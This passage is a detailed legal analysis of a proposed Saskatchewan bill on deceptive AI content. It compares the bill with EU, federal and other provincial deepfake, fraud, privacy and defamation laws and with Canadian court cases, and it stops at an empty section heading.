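| EU Article 50, deployers | Businesses, public bodies and others who use AI professionally | Deepfakes, including fake places and events, and some text on matters of public interest | A notice that does not spoil the work is enough |
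| Ottawa's digital safety bill | Social media companies | Synthetic content that people are likely to mistake for a real recording | Not reported |

Article 50 settles some of the cases that are uncertain in Saskatchewan. The comedian with the snow-shovel tax would have to disclose that her clip was made with AI, but if the satire is evident she could do so in the credits or in another way that leaves the joke intact. The cosmetics company's generator would not have to mark standard touch-ups that leave the picture substantially the same. The EU rule is narrower in that its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a deepfake of a classmate therefore has no labelling duty under Article 50, but he apparently would in Saskatchewan, where the reported duty applies to creators in general.

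The European rules may still help in Saskatchewan. A company that has built watermarking into its generator for European customers has little reason to remove it for Canadian ones, so a court there may find hidden marks in content that no Canadian law required to be marked. The penalties are much clearer in Europe, where a company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm.

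In July 2026 the federal government opened a consultation on AI transparency, which The Canadian Press reported would close on 23 September. The government asked Canadians how they should be able to tell whether they are dealing with a person or a machine, and whether AI created what they are looking at. The consultation also covered public information about what AI systems can and can't do, tracking serious AI incidents, and ways to identify AI agents that shop or send email on someone's behalf. The discussion paper listed voluntary codes, industry standards and legislation as possible tools but did not choose among them.

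McLeod introduced his bill eight weeks after the consultation closed, so Saskatchewan has chosen legislation before Ottawa has settled on an approach. The provincial and federal bills could still work well together. The federal digital safety bill would make social media companies label realistic synthetic content, including fakes whose creators are anonymous, abroad or unwilling to comply. It would not help with scam phone calls, because they don't pass through a platform that could label them.

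## What could a victim get from a court, and from whom?

The remedies that Simes describes are all against the creator. A court could order the creator to pay the victim, destroy the deepfake and remove it from platforms. The victim must therefore be able to name the creator, who must be in a place where a court order has some force. This makes the bill much more useful against a former boyfriend in Saskatchewan than against a call centre overseas.

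### Money, destruction and removal

The court would decide how much compensation to award. In a scam, it would naturally start with the money lost. Canadian courts can sometimes add an amount for distress, and when a defendant has behaved outrageously, they can award punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than make up for a loss. Simes mentions neither kind of award.

An intimate deepfake often causes no financial loss, so a judge has to decide how much money to award for humiliation. Awards in British Columbia, which has a separate law on intimate images, give some idea of the range. The province's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides many disputes online instead of in a courtroom, ordered a man to pay $20,000 for repeatedly posting intimate videos he had taken of a near stranger (Steacy, 2026). It ordered another man to pay $75,000 for sharing a woman's intimate images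 and then demanding money to remove them (The Canadian Press, 2026). The same law covers AI-generated deepfakes (B.C. government, 2026).

Simes writes that people who have "fallen prey to deepfakes" could take legal action. That sounds like people who believed a fake, but the bill presumably also covers the person shown in an intimate deepfake, who is its obvious victim. A fake advertisement has both kinds of victim. An investor who loses $50,000 to a fake video of Premier Moe has a claim for the money, and compensation is mostly what he or she would want. Moe could complain about the misuse of his face and voice, mostly to get the video removed.

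An order to destroy a deepfake can cover the creator's own copies but not those strangers have saved, and it is hard to check whether he has kept a backup. In voice cloning cases, the order should also cover the saved voice profile, which may be more dangerous than the fake recording because the software can use it to generate new speech. Similarly, a creator ordered to remove a deepfake can delete his own post if he still controls the account, but not other people's reposts.

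These orders lose much of their value if they arrive a year late, so many victims will want one before trial. The Supreme Court of Canada set a demanding test for such orders in *R. v. Canadian Broadcasting Corp.* (2018), in which prosecutors wanted the CBC to remove a young murder victim's identifying details from its website. The applicant must show a strong likelihood of winning at trial, harm that money can't repair, and more harm from refusing the order than from granting it. The prosecutors didn't meet that test. The subject of an obvious fake nude would have a much better chance, at least if she knows who made it. The bill could set an easier test.

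### Lawsuit or prosecution?

Simes writes that creators would pay compensation if they are "found guilty". That wording suggests a prosecution, since a person who loses a lawsuit is found liable. McLeod's remark that policing agencies would enforce the law also suggests prosecutions, because police do not normally investigate civil claims or collect the money afterwards. But Simes also writes that victims could take legal action themselves, which describes a civil action.

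The bill most likely creates both a civil action and at least one offence. But it may create only a civil action, in which case "guilty" may be loose wording and McLeod may have been thinking of people who defy a court order.

In a civil action, the victim has to show that her version of events is more likely true than not. She would probably need to prove that the defendant made the content, that he used AI, that the content was deceptive and that it harmed her. For an intimate image, she would presumably have to prove lack of consent instead of deception.

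A prosecutor has to prove an offence beyond a reasonable doubt, but doesn't always have to prove intent. Under *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie* (1978), the usual rule for regulatory offences is that the prosecutor proves the act, and the accused can escape conviction by showing that he took reasonable care. This rule would suit the labelling duty. An advertiser who left off a label could argue that his agency had promised to add one and that he had checked its earlier work. An offence of knowingly deceiving people would be harder to prove, because the prosecutor would also have to prove what the accused knew.

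Fines go to the government. A victim who wants her money back would need to win her own lawsuit or persuade the prosecutor to ask for compensation at sentencing.

### A $9,000 phone call

Suppose a grandmother in Regina gets a call from what sounds like her grandson, speaks to his supposed lawyer and hands $9,000 in cash to a courier. An hour later she reaches the real grandson, who has been at work all day.

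The victim has some evidence, but little of it concerns the caller. Her phone shows the time of the call and a number, which may be false. The bank has a record of the withdrawal, and a neighbour's doorbell camera may have filmed the courier. Her grandson can testify that he never called. She probably has no recording of the call. Canadian law lets people record their own calls, but few would think to do it while a grandchild seems to be crying on the line.

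To use the bill, she also has to show that AI produced the voice, which she wouldn't need to do in an ordinary fraud claim. She can testify that she has known her grandson's voice for twenty years and that the voice on the call was his. A judge might find that enough to make cloning more likely than not. But a defendant could answer that she heard half a minute of sobbing on a bad line, and that an actor could have faked it.

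**The claim will most likely fail when she tries to identify the caller.** Her phone company may know only which company passed it the call. That company may have received it from a third, and the trail may end at an internet calling account that somebody abroad opened under a false name. A court can order companies to disclose their records, but the legal fees for one or two such orders could easily exceed $9,000. Police can seek a production order, which compels a company to hand over records, and she wouldn't have to pay for it. But police may have more urgent cases, and they wouldn't necessarily share the records with her.

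Police might catch the courier instead, as they did in Regina in December 2025. But a courier who only collects cash hasn't created AI content, so the bill as reported would not seem to apply to him. The grandmother could sue him under older law for his part in the fraud. A restitution order at his sentencing would be better for her, because the prosecutor would do most of the legal work. If he doesn't pay, she can file the order with a civil court and enforce it like a judgment.

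Suppose she is lucky, and police trace the call to a 24-year-old in Saskatoon whose laptop has a voice profile with her grandson's name on it. She generally has two years to sue. Her $9,000 claim is well within the small claims limit in Provincial Court, which has been at least $30,000 since 2016, and many people appear there without a lawyer. But small claims are mainly about money and property. Unless the bill lets Provincial Court order the voice profile destroyed, she would probably have to seek that order from the Court of King's Bench, the province's superior court, which would be slower and more expensive.

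The laptop makes the case fairly easy to prove if the police release the evidence. If the man ignores the claim, she can ask for judgment without a full trial. The judge would then order him to pay $9,000, probably with interest and some of her costs.

The court doesn't collect the money for her, so she has to register the judgment and ask the sheriff to seize his property, his bank balance or part of his wages. If he has spent the money and has no job, she may wait for years. Bankruptcy would not clear the debt, because federal law generally keeps debts from fraud in force.

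### Finding an anonymous maker

Canadian lawyers use the term "Norwich order" for a court order that makes an outsider identify a wrongdoer. The term comes from a 1973 English case in which the company Norwich Pharmacal wanted to know who was importing a chemical that infringed its patent. Customs officials had the importers' names. Although the officials had done nothing wrong, the House of Lords made them disclose the names because the imports had passed through their control.

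Before making such an order, a Canadian judge considers whether the applicant has a genuine claim, whether the company is involved in what happened, even innocently, and whether it is the only practical source of the information. The judge also weighs the user's privacy against the interests of justice, which gives an anonymous satirist some protection from a politician who merely wants to know who is mocking him. The applicant may also have to pay the company's costs. In *Rogers Communications v. Voltage Pictures* (2018), film producers wanted the names of internet subscribers whom they accused of sharing films illegally. The Supreme Court of Canada held that Rogers, the internet provider, could recover its reasonable costs of complying with a Norwich order.

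To identify the maker of a deepfake on social media, a victim often needs two court orders, one for the platform and one for an internet provider. The platform can disclose the account's email address and the IP addresses used to access it. The internet provider can then match one of those IP addresses to a subscriber. The victim has to act quickly, because companies don't keep these records forever. The subscriber also may not be the maker, since a family can share one connection.

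This would often be enough to find a teenager who used their home internet connection to post a fake nude of a classmate. It would be much less effective against a professional who hides his internet address and opens accounts with stolen details. An advertisement also leaves a payment record with the platform, but a professional may have used a stolen credit card.

Many of the records are in the United States. A Saskatchewan court can order an American platform to disclose them, but if the platform refuses, the victim may need an American court as well. A US federal law lets judges there order disclosure for a foreign lawsuit. A victim who lost $900,000 might pay lawyers in two countries to use this law, but one who lost $9,000 almost certainly would not.

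The bill could make Norwich orders easier to get in some cases, because an applicant must have a genuine claim. Not every deepfake clearly gives rise to one now. Suppose someone posts a realistic but harmless-looking video of a farmer praising a brand of fertilizer he has never used. The video may not damage his reputation, and he has lost no money. A right to sue over deceptive AI content could give him grounds to seek an order disclosing the maker's name.

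### Makers outside Canada

A Saskatchewan court can hear a case against a foreigner if the dispute has a real and substantial connection to the province. The grandmother would have little trouble showing this, since she heard the lie, believed it and lost her money in Regina. She would still have to deliver the court papers to the defendant, which can take months through official channels abroad. If he doesn't respond, she can win by default.

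The difficulty is collecting the money after winning the case. The sheriff in Regina can't seize a bank account in another country, so the victim has to ask a court there to recognize her judgment. Recognition is fairly routine between Canadian provinces, although it still takes time and money. In other countries, the outcome depends on local law and on finding property to seize.

An order to pay compensation is usually easier to enforce abroad than an order to remove content. Most American states have procedures for enforcing foreign money judgments. But American courts are wary of foreign orders that restrict speech, and a 2010 federal law, the SPEECH Act, bars them from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American protections for speech. An investment scam victim who traces the fake to a man in Florida could therefore have a decent chance of collecting compensation,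 while a politician might be unable to make the same man delete an insulting fake.

### Does the bill bind platforms?

Judging by Simes's report, a victim could get a court order against the content's creator but probably not against a platform. He writes that courts could force "creators" to destroy the content and remove it from platforms. Another sentence in the report refers to courts ordering the removal of manipulative AI content without specifying who would have to remove it, but he describes no duty or penalty for platforms. McLeod's department could have used its own Defamation Act as a model for including them, since that act authorizes takedown and de-indexing orders against third parties, as Law360 Canada reported.

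This could be a serious gap, because a platform can remove a video even when nobody can find its maker. *Intimate Image Abuse in the Age of Deepfakes* (Marck, 2026) describes a similar gap in Alberta's law on intimate images, which does not expressly authorize removal orders against platforms. Victims there have to use ordinary civil proceedings or ask the platform to remove the image. Asking is often quickest, but the platform then decides under its own rules.

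There is also a case for leaving platforms out. Privacy lawyer David Fraser warned that a private member's bill to regulate deepfakes online, introduced by federal MP Michael Coteau in May 2026, would place an undue burden on platforms (Guly, 2026, *MP’s deepfakes bill would burden platforms, privacy lawyer says*). This objection is much stronger against a duty to search for deepfakes than against a duty to obey a court order, because a platform under a court order only has to remove content that a judge has already examined.

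### Google and the disappearing distributor

Even if the bill doesn't mention platforms, a Saskatchewan court may be able to issue orders that bind them. The leading case is *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc.*, decided by the Supreme Court of Canada in 2017. Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused its former distributor Datalink of relabelling its products and using its trade secrets to make a competing product. Datalink left the province, ignored court orders and kept selling online from an unknown location.

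Google removed more than 300 of Datalink's pages from its Canadian search results. Datalink moved its sales material to new pages, and buyers in other countries could still find it. A British Columbia judge then ordered Google to stop listing Datalink's websites anywhere in the world while the lawsuit continued.

The Supreme Court upheld the order by seven votes to two. Google had broken no law, but its search results were helping Datalink do harm. Most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, so an order limited to Canada would not have worked. The majority added that Google could ask the British Columbia court to change the order if it could show that obeying would break another country's laws. Google then persuaded a federal judge in California to block the order's enforcement in the United States. But in 2018 the British Columbia court refused to lift the order, because the American ruling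 did not require Google to violate it.

A victim in Saskatchewan could use the Equustek case to argue that a search engine or platform should help stop a deepfake whose maker is hiding. This is unlikely to be quick or cheap, since Equustek needed several years even though it was a business with lawyers and knew whom it was suing. It won only a de-indexing order, which makes a page harder to find but leaves it online.

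### The dispute over an image on X

A recent dispute in British Columbia suggests that worldwide removal is harder to get than *Equustek* might imply. In March 2025, the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered internet companies, including the social media platform X, to remove and delete an intimate image of a woman known publicly as TR. X geoblocked the image in Canada but left it visible elsewhere. It blocked the whole country because it could not block a single province.

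TR went back to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, and in *Re X Corp* (2025) its vice-chair, Eric Regehr, ordered X to pay $100,000. He found that X had received a clear order and had done less than it required. In his view, geoblocking was no real solution, because TR still lived with knowing that most of the world could see the image, and people in Canada could get around the block with a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be in another country.

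X argued that British Columbia's authority ended at its borders. Regehr found that *Equustek* did not apply because the judge in that case had used a court's general power to grant injunctions, while Regehr's order rested on a statute. He had no authority to decide whether the constitution allowed a provincial statute to reach that far, so he presumed that the law was valid.

The $100,000 penalty was the most the regulation let him impose at one time. Without that cap, the daily maximum of $5,000 would have come to $460,000 over the 92 days he counted. The money was payable to the provincial government, not to TR. A Saskatchewan law with similar penalties might push a platform to act, but it would not compensate the victim.

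X asked a court to review the tribunal's decision. In a statement from the B.C. government (2025), Attorney General Niki Sharma said she was deeply disturbed by the challenge. Meanwhile, the image stayed up outside Canada, and TR applied for a second $100,000 penalty.

She lost on 2 November 2026. X had submitted far more evidence this time, including an affidavit from a legal expert who argued that the image would be legal in the United States (Steacy, 2026, *X can't be ordered to delete intimate image from platform*). Regehr found that X had still not followed the strict terms of the order, but had made "every reasonable effort" to comply by geoblocking the image. He relied on comity, the principle that courts should respect the authority of other countries. He said that forcing X to delete the image everywhere would in effect govern how a foreign company operates in a foreign country (The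 Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. tribunal rules X can't be fined*).

The two news reports disagree about the first penalty. The Canadian Press reports that Regehr reversed it. Steacy reports only that Regehr refused to add another, and that no court decision on X's challenge to the first had been published. Steacy is more likely to be right, because TR applied for an additional penalty, so the first probably still stands until the court rules.

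This decision doesn't bind judges in Saskatchewan, and the court reviewing the first penalty could disagree with it. But a large platform facing a Saskatchewan order would probably make the same argument and offer to block the content in Canada. For a fake investment advertisement aimed at people in the province, blocking would be almost as good as deletion, because most potential victims could no longer see it. Blocking would help the victim of an intimate deepfake much less, because the deepfake can still humiliate them wherever people can see it.

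The dispute also shows that a victim who sues a platform may be asked to pay its legal fees. TR represented herself, and her 2025 written arguments, drafted with AI, included a quotation that did not exist. X had a lawyer and later asked her to pay about US$119,000 in legal fees. Regehr refused, partly because such an order could deter other victims. In the Court of King's Bench, the loser normally pays part of the winner's costs, so someone who sues a platform there and loses could face a substantial bill.

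### Who is within reach?

The bill would be another tool for grandparents who get scam calls, as McKendrick said, but it would probably work worst against those calls. If the bill creates an offence, police would have another possible charge, but they would still have to find the caller.

The bill is much more useful against people the victim knows or can easily trace, such as a former partner who makes a fake nude or a local company that clones a radio host's voice for an advertisement. These people have addresses and often jobs, and they may care what a judge thinks of them. Many would settle or delete the content after a letter from a lawyer, so the bill could help victims who never go to court.

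The British Columbia awards support this view, since in both cases the tribunal had a particular man to hold responsible. But a victim can collect only what the defendant is able to pay. If the maker is a student with no savings, the victim may wait a long time for compensation, and an order to delete the picture the same day would be worth more to her.

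## What does the bill add to laws already in force in Saskatchewan?

A new Defamation Act took effect in Saskatchewan on 1 October 2026, less than seven weeks before McLeod introduced the bill. SaskToday's *Modernized defamation laws reflect the digital age* (2026) reports that the justice ministry presented the act as better protection against online misinformation. Yet Simes reported that McKendrick, speaking at the bill's launch about callers who pose as grandchildren, said "there's nothing that the authorities are able to do, because there is no legislation".

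He was wrong about those calls, which are crimes whether or not the caller uses AI. He may have meant that no law mentions AI scams by name, but the Criminal Code doesn't need to mention voice cloning to cover its use in scams. His remark is more accurate for fake nudes of adults, where the criminal law has had a gap, and for fakes that mislead people without causing financial loss or damaging anyone's reputation.

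### Fraud and impersonation

The federal Criminal Code applies across Canada. Its fraud offence requires a dishonest act, such as a lie, that costs someone money or puts their money at risk. The accused must have known that they were lying and that the victim could lose money. The maximum sentence is 14 years for amounts over $5,000 and two years for smaller amounts. A serious impact on an elderly victim is a reason for a harsher sentence.

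A scam caller can also commit identity fraud, which means fraudulently posing as a real person to gain something or to put someone at a disadvantage. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. The offence depends on what the caller intended, so he commits it even if the person he calls hangs up.

Identity theft might apply before a scammer phones anybody. The Criminal Code makes it a crime to obtain or keep someone's identity information for use in an offence such as fraud, and it lists a "voice print" as identity information. That term normally means the voice measurements a bank's phone system uses to recognize a customer. The voice profile in a cloning program is similar enough that a prosecutor could reasonably try the charge against someone who kept one for a scam.

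The victim can already sue for fraud without a new statute. In *Bruno Appliance and Furniture v. Hryniak* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada set out what she must prove: the caller made a false statement, he knew it was false or didn't care whether it was, it caused her to act, and she lost money as a result. She doesn't have to prove that AI produced the voice, as she would under the bill as reported. The bill therefore seems to give her a claim that is harder to prove than the one she already has, unless its text makes something else easier, for example by not requiring proof of what the caller knew.

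### Fake endorsements

A fake endorsement that lures people into a scam is fraud too, but some fake endorsements sell real products. If a Regina furnace company cloned a well-known football player's voice for a radio advertisement, and its furnaces worked well, prosecutors might have trouble proving fraud.

Provincial consumer law fits this case better. The Consumer Protection and Business Practices Act forbids unfair practices by businesses that supply goods or services to consumers. A business breaks it by doing or saying something that might reasonably mislead a consumer, or by claiming an approval that its product doesn't have. The furnace company appears to have done both. A customer can sue, and the province's financial regulator, which also handles consumer protection, can investigate. The company's intentions matter much less than the effect on a reasonable customer, so the test resembles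 the one in the bill's labelling duty. The act dates from 2013, and only a few of its provisions were not yet in force in June 2026, according to The Saskatchewan Gazette (2026), the province's official journal.

Consumer law applies only to people who supply something, so it doesn't cover a caller who poses as a grandson or a group that posts a fake video of a politician to embarrass him. Fake trading platforms fall mainly under securities law. Consumer law also protects the customer but not the football player who is impersonated.

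The player can sue under Saskatchewan's Privacy Act, which dates from the 1970s. The Act's examples of privacy violations include using someone's name, likeness or voice without consent to promote a product or for other gain. The player wouldn't have to prove that the advertisement harmed him. A judge could award damages, order the company to stop and make it hand over its profits. The company might argue that a synthetic voice isn't his, since lawmakers in the 1970s were presumably thinking of photographs and recordings, but that argument looks weak if it chose the voice because listeners would recognize it.

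Premier Moe therefore probably had a claim against the makers of the cryptocurrency videos before McLeod's bill existed, but nobody could find them.

The main limit of this part of the Privacy Act is that it requires gain. If a fertilizer company fakes a video of a farmer praising its product, the farmer likely has a claim. If a stranger makes the same video and gains nothing from it, the farmer would have to rely on the act's general protection of privacy, and it's hard to say what private matter the video invades. The bill might give him a claim in that case, depending on how it defines harm.

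### Intimate images

Since 2015, the Criminal Code has made it an offence to share an intimate image of someone without their consent. But the Code defines an intimate image as a visual recording of a person, made in circumstances where they could reasonably expect privacy. A fake nude doesn't record anything that happened, so the offence probably doesn't cover it. The law on sexual images of children also covers depictions that are not recordings, so a sexual deepfake of a 15-year-old can already be a serious crime.

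When a fake depicts an adult, police may be able to charge the maker with other offences if the maker also threatens, extorts or repeatedly harasses the victim. A man who posts one fake nude of a colleague and never contacts her might not have committed any of these offences. McKendrick's description of the authorities as helpless fits the colleague's case much better than the case of a grandparent who gets a scam call.

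A federal bill, C-16, would fill this gap by extending the offence to realistic fakes. *Bill to criminalize AI sexual deepfakes will include 'nearly nude' images* (Rana, 2026) reports that MPs widened the bill in May 2026 to cover "nearly nude" images, although Rhéal Fortin of the Bloc Québécois objected that the phrase was too vague. His objection was reasonable, because people need to know what a criminal law forbids, but without the change a maker might have escaped the law by leaving some clothing in the picture. The bill had not yet become law then, and the gap remains until it does.

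Victims in Saskatchewan have had a better option in civil law. Since 2018, the Privacy Act has allowed them to sue a person who shares an intimate image without consent, and its rules have reportedly covered altered images since 2021. Swift Current Online's *Bill introduced to protect people from their intimate images being circulated* reports that the government proposed making the person who shared the image prove a reasonable basis for doing so, and letting victims use small claims court for amounts under $30,000.

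A woman whose former boyfriend edits her holiday photograph into a nude and posts it therefore seems to have a claim already. She might be worse off under McLeod's bill if it required her to prove that she had not consented. Her claim is less clear if he generates the whole picture from a written description. He could then argue that there was no original image to alter, a point the bill could settle in one sentence.

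The bill and the Privacy Act also seem to cover different people. The Privacy Act's rules on intimate images apply to anyone who distributes the image, including a classmate who forwards it, while the bill, as reported, applies to the creator. The bill might add a useful way for a victim to get a fake destroyed before anyone has shared it, but it would do less about people who forward it afterwards.

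Another provincial law may help when the person who made the fake is the victim's current or former partner. The Cyberstalking and Coercive Control Act, in force since 4 December 2025, added cyberstalking, online harassment and controlling behaviour to the province's definition of interpersonal violence. Victims can sue for damages and obtain emergency orders against people who pose a risk of future violence, according to OHS Insider (2025), a workplace-safety publication. If a woman's former husband keeps posting fakes of her, an emergency order could help her more than a lawsuit. But the law covers violence in close relationships, so she couldn't use it against a stranger.

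A victim may not want a prosecution. According to Chambers' *Defamation & Reputation Management 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, critics say criminal proceedings over intimate images deprive victims of a voice. Those proceedings can lead to probation or jail, while a civil case centres on money. Many victims mostly want the picture removed. Bill C-34, the federal digital safety bill, which BD&P's *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons* dates to 10 June 2026, could help them. It would require platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including sexualized deepfakes, within 24 hours of someone flagging them, according to Unpublished (2026), a Canadian news site.

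### The Defamation Act

The Defamation Act overlaps with the AI bill more than any other provincial law does. It replaced a 1909 statute, parts of which dated to 1843. The Law Reform Commission of Saskatchewan began consulting on defamation in June 2022 and made 19 recommendations in March 2024. A committee spent less than half an hour on the resulting bill on 13 April 2026, and members gave it third reading the next day. It received royal assent on 14 May, according to The Saskatchewan Gazette.

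Suppose someone posts a fake recording in which a school principal in Moose Jaw insults Indigenous pupils. In a defamation suit, under the Supreme Court of Canada's test in *Grant v. Torstar* (2009), she has to show that the recording would lower her reputation with a reasonable person, that it refers to her, and that the defendant communicated it to at least one other person. She doesn't have to prove that the defendant meant to hurt her or used AI. She also doesn't have to prove that the recording is fake, because the law presumes that a defamatory statement is false and leaves the defendant to prove otherwise.

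He could raise other defences, such as fair comment, which protects honest opinions on matters of public interest. But the opinion must be based on fact, and a realistic recording of words she never spoke looks like an invented fact. The defence would be stronger if the recording were an obvious parody of her real views.

The old law separated libel, which is mostly written, from slander, which is mostly spoken. People could have argued over which one a voice clone was. The new act treats both as defamation and applies the same rules in print and online. McLeod told members at second reading that the old distinction had led to different standards of liability, according to the Legislative Assembly of Saskatchewan.

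The committee also added the clause "if defamation is proved, damage shall be presumed", according to the Legislative Assembly of Saskatchewan's *Standing Committee on Intergovernmental Affairs and Justice* (2026). The principal therefore wouldn't need to prove harm, such as the loss of her job or friends. A judge would still set the amount of damages, taking into account her conduct, her standing and how widely the recording spread. As a rough guide, a Saskatchewan judge awarded an academic $70,000 in March 2026 over statements that she had pretended to be Indigenous to further her career, according to CBC News' *Indigenous identity researcher loses defamation case in Sask* (2026). The judge applied the old law, but the new one probably wouldn't have changed the award much, because Canadian judges already presumed harm once a plaintiff had proved defamation.

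The takedown and de-indexing orders matter more for deepfakes. McLeod explained at second reading that a publication may remain in many places after the original is removed. Courts can therefore order internet intermediaries, such as platforms and search engines, to remove it or stop listing it. 650 CKOM reported that these orders are for harmful content that keeps circulating after its first publication, a description that fits a successful deepfake. The principal would still have to persuade a judge that the recording is defamatory, and a foreign platform might resist, but she could use a statute that covers intermediaries directly, which the AI bill apparently does not.

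The act's single publication rule is a drawback for some victims. It treats a publication and later republications by the same publisher as one claim, so the time limit for suing doesn't restart when the publisher posts the material again. The rule is sensible for a newspaper archive, but the maker of the principal's recording could post it, wait until her time to sue has run out and then post it again to a much larger audience. A new claim under the AI bill might avoid this, but only if the bill doesn't copy the rule.

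The government rejected only one of the commission's recommendations, to consider a law against strategic lawsuits against public participation ("SLAPPs"), which plaintiffs bring mainly to silence critics. Under an anti-SLAPP law, a defendant who spoke on a matter of public interest can ask for an early dismissal. The plaintiff must then show that the claim has substantial merit, that the defendant has no valid defence, and that the harm from the speech outweighs the public interest in it.

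Darcy McGovern, a justice ministry official, told the committee that it was difficult to establish that Saskatchewan had such a problem, and that the court could already strike out abusive claims. NDP member Nicole Sarauer replied that people who had spoken publicly about sexual harassment had come to her after defamation suits effectively silenced them. McLeod said the door "isn't slammed" on the idea.

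Sarauer's argument is stronger now that the government wants to create another ground for suing over speech. A comedian who makes a fake video of a rich businessman could face claims under both laws, and even a weak claim can cost her a lot of money before a judge dismisses it.

### When a deepfake isn't defamatory

A flattering fake usually isn't defamatory. If a restaurant posts a fake video of a hockey player praising its burgers, most people will think no less of him. But an endorsement can imply something discreditable that isn't obvious at first. In *Tolley v. Fry* (1931), an English chocolate company used a drawing of a leading amateur golfer in an advertisement without asking him. The House of Lords accepted that the advertisement could be defamatory, because people might conclude that he had taken money and compromised his amateur status. By the same reasoning, a fake of Moe praising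 a cryptocurrency platform could be defamatory if viewers concluded that he was using his office to promote a dubious investment.

Defamation law also doesn't help people who believe a fake. An investor who loses $50,000 after watching the Moe video can't sue over damage to Moe's reputation. The law doesn't protect the dead either, so a family couldn't use it against someone who faked a confession by their late father.

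A clear label can weaken a defamation claim, because a recording that everyone knows is fake may not convey anything false about the person. This is a particular problem for victims of fake intimate images, which can humiliate them even when nobody is fooled. The Privacy Act suits these victims much better because a claim under it doesn't depend on what viewers believe.

The bill's clearest addition is the labelling duty. Existing provincial law can punish a business for misleading its customers, but it doesn't seem to require an ordinary person to label a realistic AI video that doesn't sell anything or defame anyone. The bill's other additions depend much more on its wording, as the table shows.

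| Harm | Existing remedies | What the bill would add |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned-voice fraud | Charges of fraud, identity fraud and perhaps identity theft; a lawsuit for the lost money | Probably little; perhaps another charge, if the bill covers live calls |
| Fake endorsement | Fraud charges for scams; consumer and securities law; a Privacy Act claim by the person shown | A labelling duty; destruction orders; perhaps a claim when the maker gained nothing |
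| Fake intimate image | A Privacy Act claim against whoever shares it; emergency orders in some close relationships; criminal charges in some cases | Perhaps a claim against a maker who hasn't shared it; clearer cover for fully synthetic images |
| Reputational fake | Damages, takedown orders and de-indexing orders under the Defamation Act | A labelling duty; perhaps a claim when the fake is deceptive but not defamatory |

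## Is Saskatchewan the first in Canada to do this?

At the bill's launch, McLeod said that Saskatchewan is the first Canadian jurisdiction to provide a legislative framework on deceptive AI. In his report, Simes noted that Alberta had already prohibited fake AI content depicting politicians. Manitoba and the federal government had also legislated against election deepfakes by then, and people in several provinces could sue over fake intimate images.

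Saskatchewan was therefore not the first to regulate deepfakes, but McLeod didn't quite say it was. The earlier laws each cover one kind of fake, while his bill seems to cover deceptive AI content in general. He could fairly argue that only a law that broad counts as a framework. The word "provide" is harder to defend, because a bill has no legal effect until it becomes law.

### Deepfakes in elections

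Manitoba acted a year before Saskatchewan. *Canada’s Manitoba Introduces an Election Misinformation Bill* (Boufous, 2025) reports that the Manitoba legislature passed a bill on 6 November 2025 with fines of up to $20,000 a day for spreading election disinformation or deepfakes of candidates. The bill aimed to separate accidental misinformation from deceptive content, so a voter who shares a fake in good faith should not be fined. Political parties would also have to publish codes of ethics for their advertising and explain how they handle complaints, according to Western Standard's *Manitoba bill targets ‘deep fakes,’ election misinformation*.

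Manitoba's chief electoral officer, Shipra Verma, had asked for protection against falsehoods about election workers, voting equipment and the electoral system. People can type such falsehoods without using AI, and in that respect Manitoba's law is broader than the Saskatchewan bill, which seems to cover only audio and visual content.

Alberta followed with a deepfake ban in Bill 23, which also changed the rules for citizens' petitions and for publishing public-sector salaries. Justice Minister Mickey Amery said deepfakes would keep improving and were becoming harder for people to tell from reality, according to Biometric Update's *Alberta crafts laws to crack down on deepfake misinformation, exploitation*. The bill had received royal assent by 6 May 2026, according to Alberta Municipalities' *Update from the legislature* (2026). The ban probably took effect on assent, since the bill sets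 later dates for some other parts but not for this one.

As introduced, Alberta's *Justice Statutes Amendment Act, 2026* (Legislative Assembly of Alberta, 2026) protects party leaders, ministers, members of the assembly and candidates, including people seeking a nomination or a party's leadership. It also protects election officials and former employees of the election offices.

A deepfake of one of these people has to be realistic enough to make a reasonable person believe the person shown said or did something they did not. It also has to depend substantially on technology rather than on an impersonator's skill. The definition doesn't mention AI, so a fake made with older editing software would count too.

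Alberta's law is stricter for people who make deepfakes than for people who share them. Making a deepfake is illegal if publishing it would be likely to mislead voters about what the person depicted said or did, even if the maker never publishes it and doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Sharing one is illegal only if the sharer intends to mislead voters. A researcher in Edmonton who makes realistic fakes of ministers to test detection software could therefore break the law without showing them to anybody, while someone who finds a fake online, believes it and sends it to thousands of people would not be breaking it.

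These provisions are not limited to election campaigns. If scammers made a fake video of Alberta's premier promoting cryptocurrency, the ban would probably apply at any time, because the video would mislead voters about what she had said. But the ban does not help investors who lose money because of the video.

Alberta's Election Commissioner, who investigates breaches of election law, can order someone in writing to stop making or sharing a deepfake and to destroy it. A person who disobeys can be fined up to $10,000 a day, and an organization up to $100,000 a day. For the original breach, the commissioner can also impose a penalty of up to $10,000 on a person or $100,000 on an organization, or send a letter of reprimand. The Chief Electoral Officer can have deepfakes removed and isn't liable for trespass when taking down a sign or poster. The text doesn't specify how that officer would get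 a foreign platform to delete a video.

This system is much cheaper for the person shown in a deepfake than suing, since a public official does the work. But the official still has to find the maker, and the penalties don't compensate anyone.

The ban exempts only deepfakes whose subject has consented. The lack of an exemption for parody or satire is a serious flaw, because politicians seldom consent to mockery. The definition protects the most obvious jokes because it excludes deepfakes that no reasonable person would believe. It gives much less protection to a comedian who makes a realistic clip of Alberta's premier announcing a fictional tax. Some viewers could believe the clip, and the comedian's good intentions would not make it legal to create. The ban would not apply if she dressed as the premier and did the voice herself.

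The commissioner may well leave comedians alone, but they would be relying on an official's restraint. A clear label would be safer, because viewers who know a clip is fake are unlikely to be misled. Alberta's law therefore gives satirists a strong reason to label their work, even though it doesn't require them to.

The federal Strong and Free Elections Act, Bill C-25, which received royal assent in June 2026, gives satirists more protection. According to BetaKit, a person breaks it only if they intend to mislead, and parody and satire are a defence. A comedian charged over a clip of a federal leader would have good grounds to argue that she didn't mean to mislead anyone and that the clip was satire.

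The intent requirement also makes the federal ban harder to enforce. Someone who posts a fake of a candidate two days before a vote can say he thought everyone would get the joke, and a prosecutor would have to prove otherwise. Alberta's rule on making deepfakes avoids that problem, but it does so by covering people who meant no harm.

### Fake intimate images

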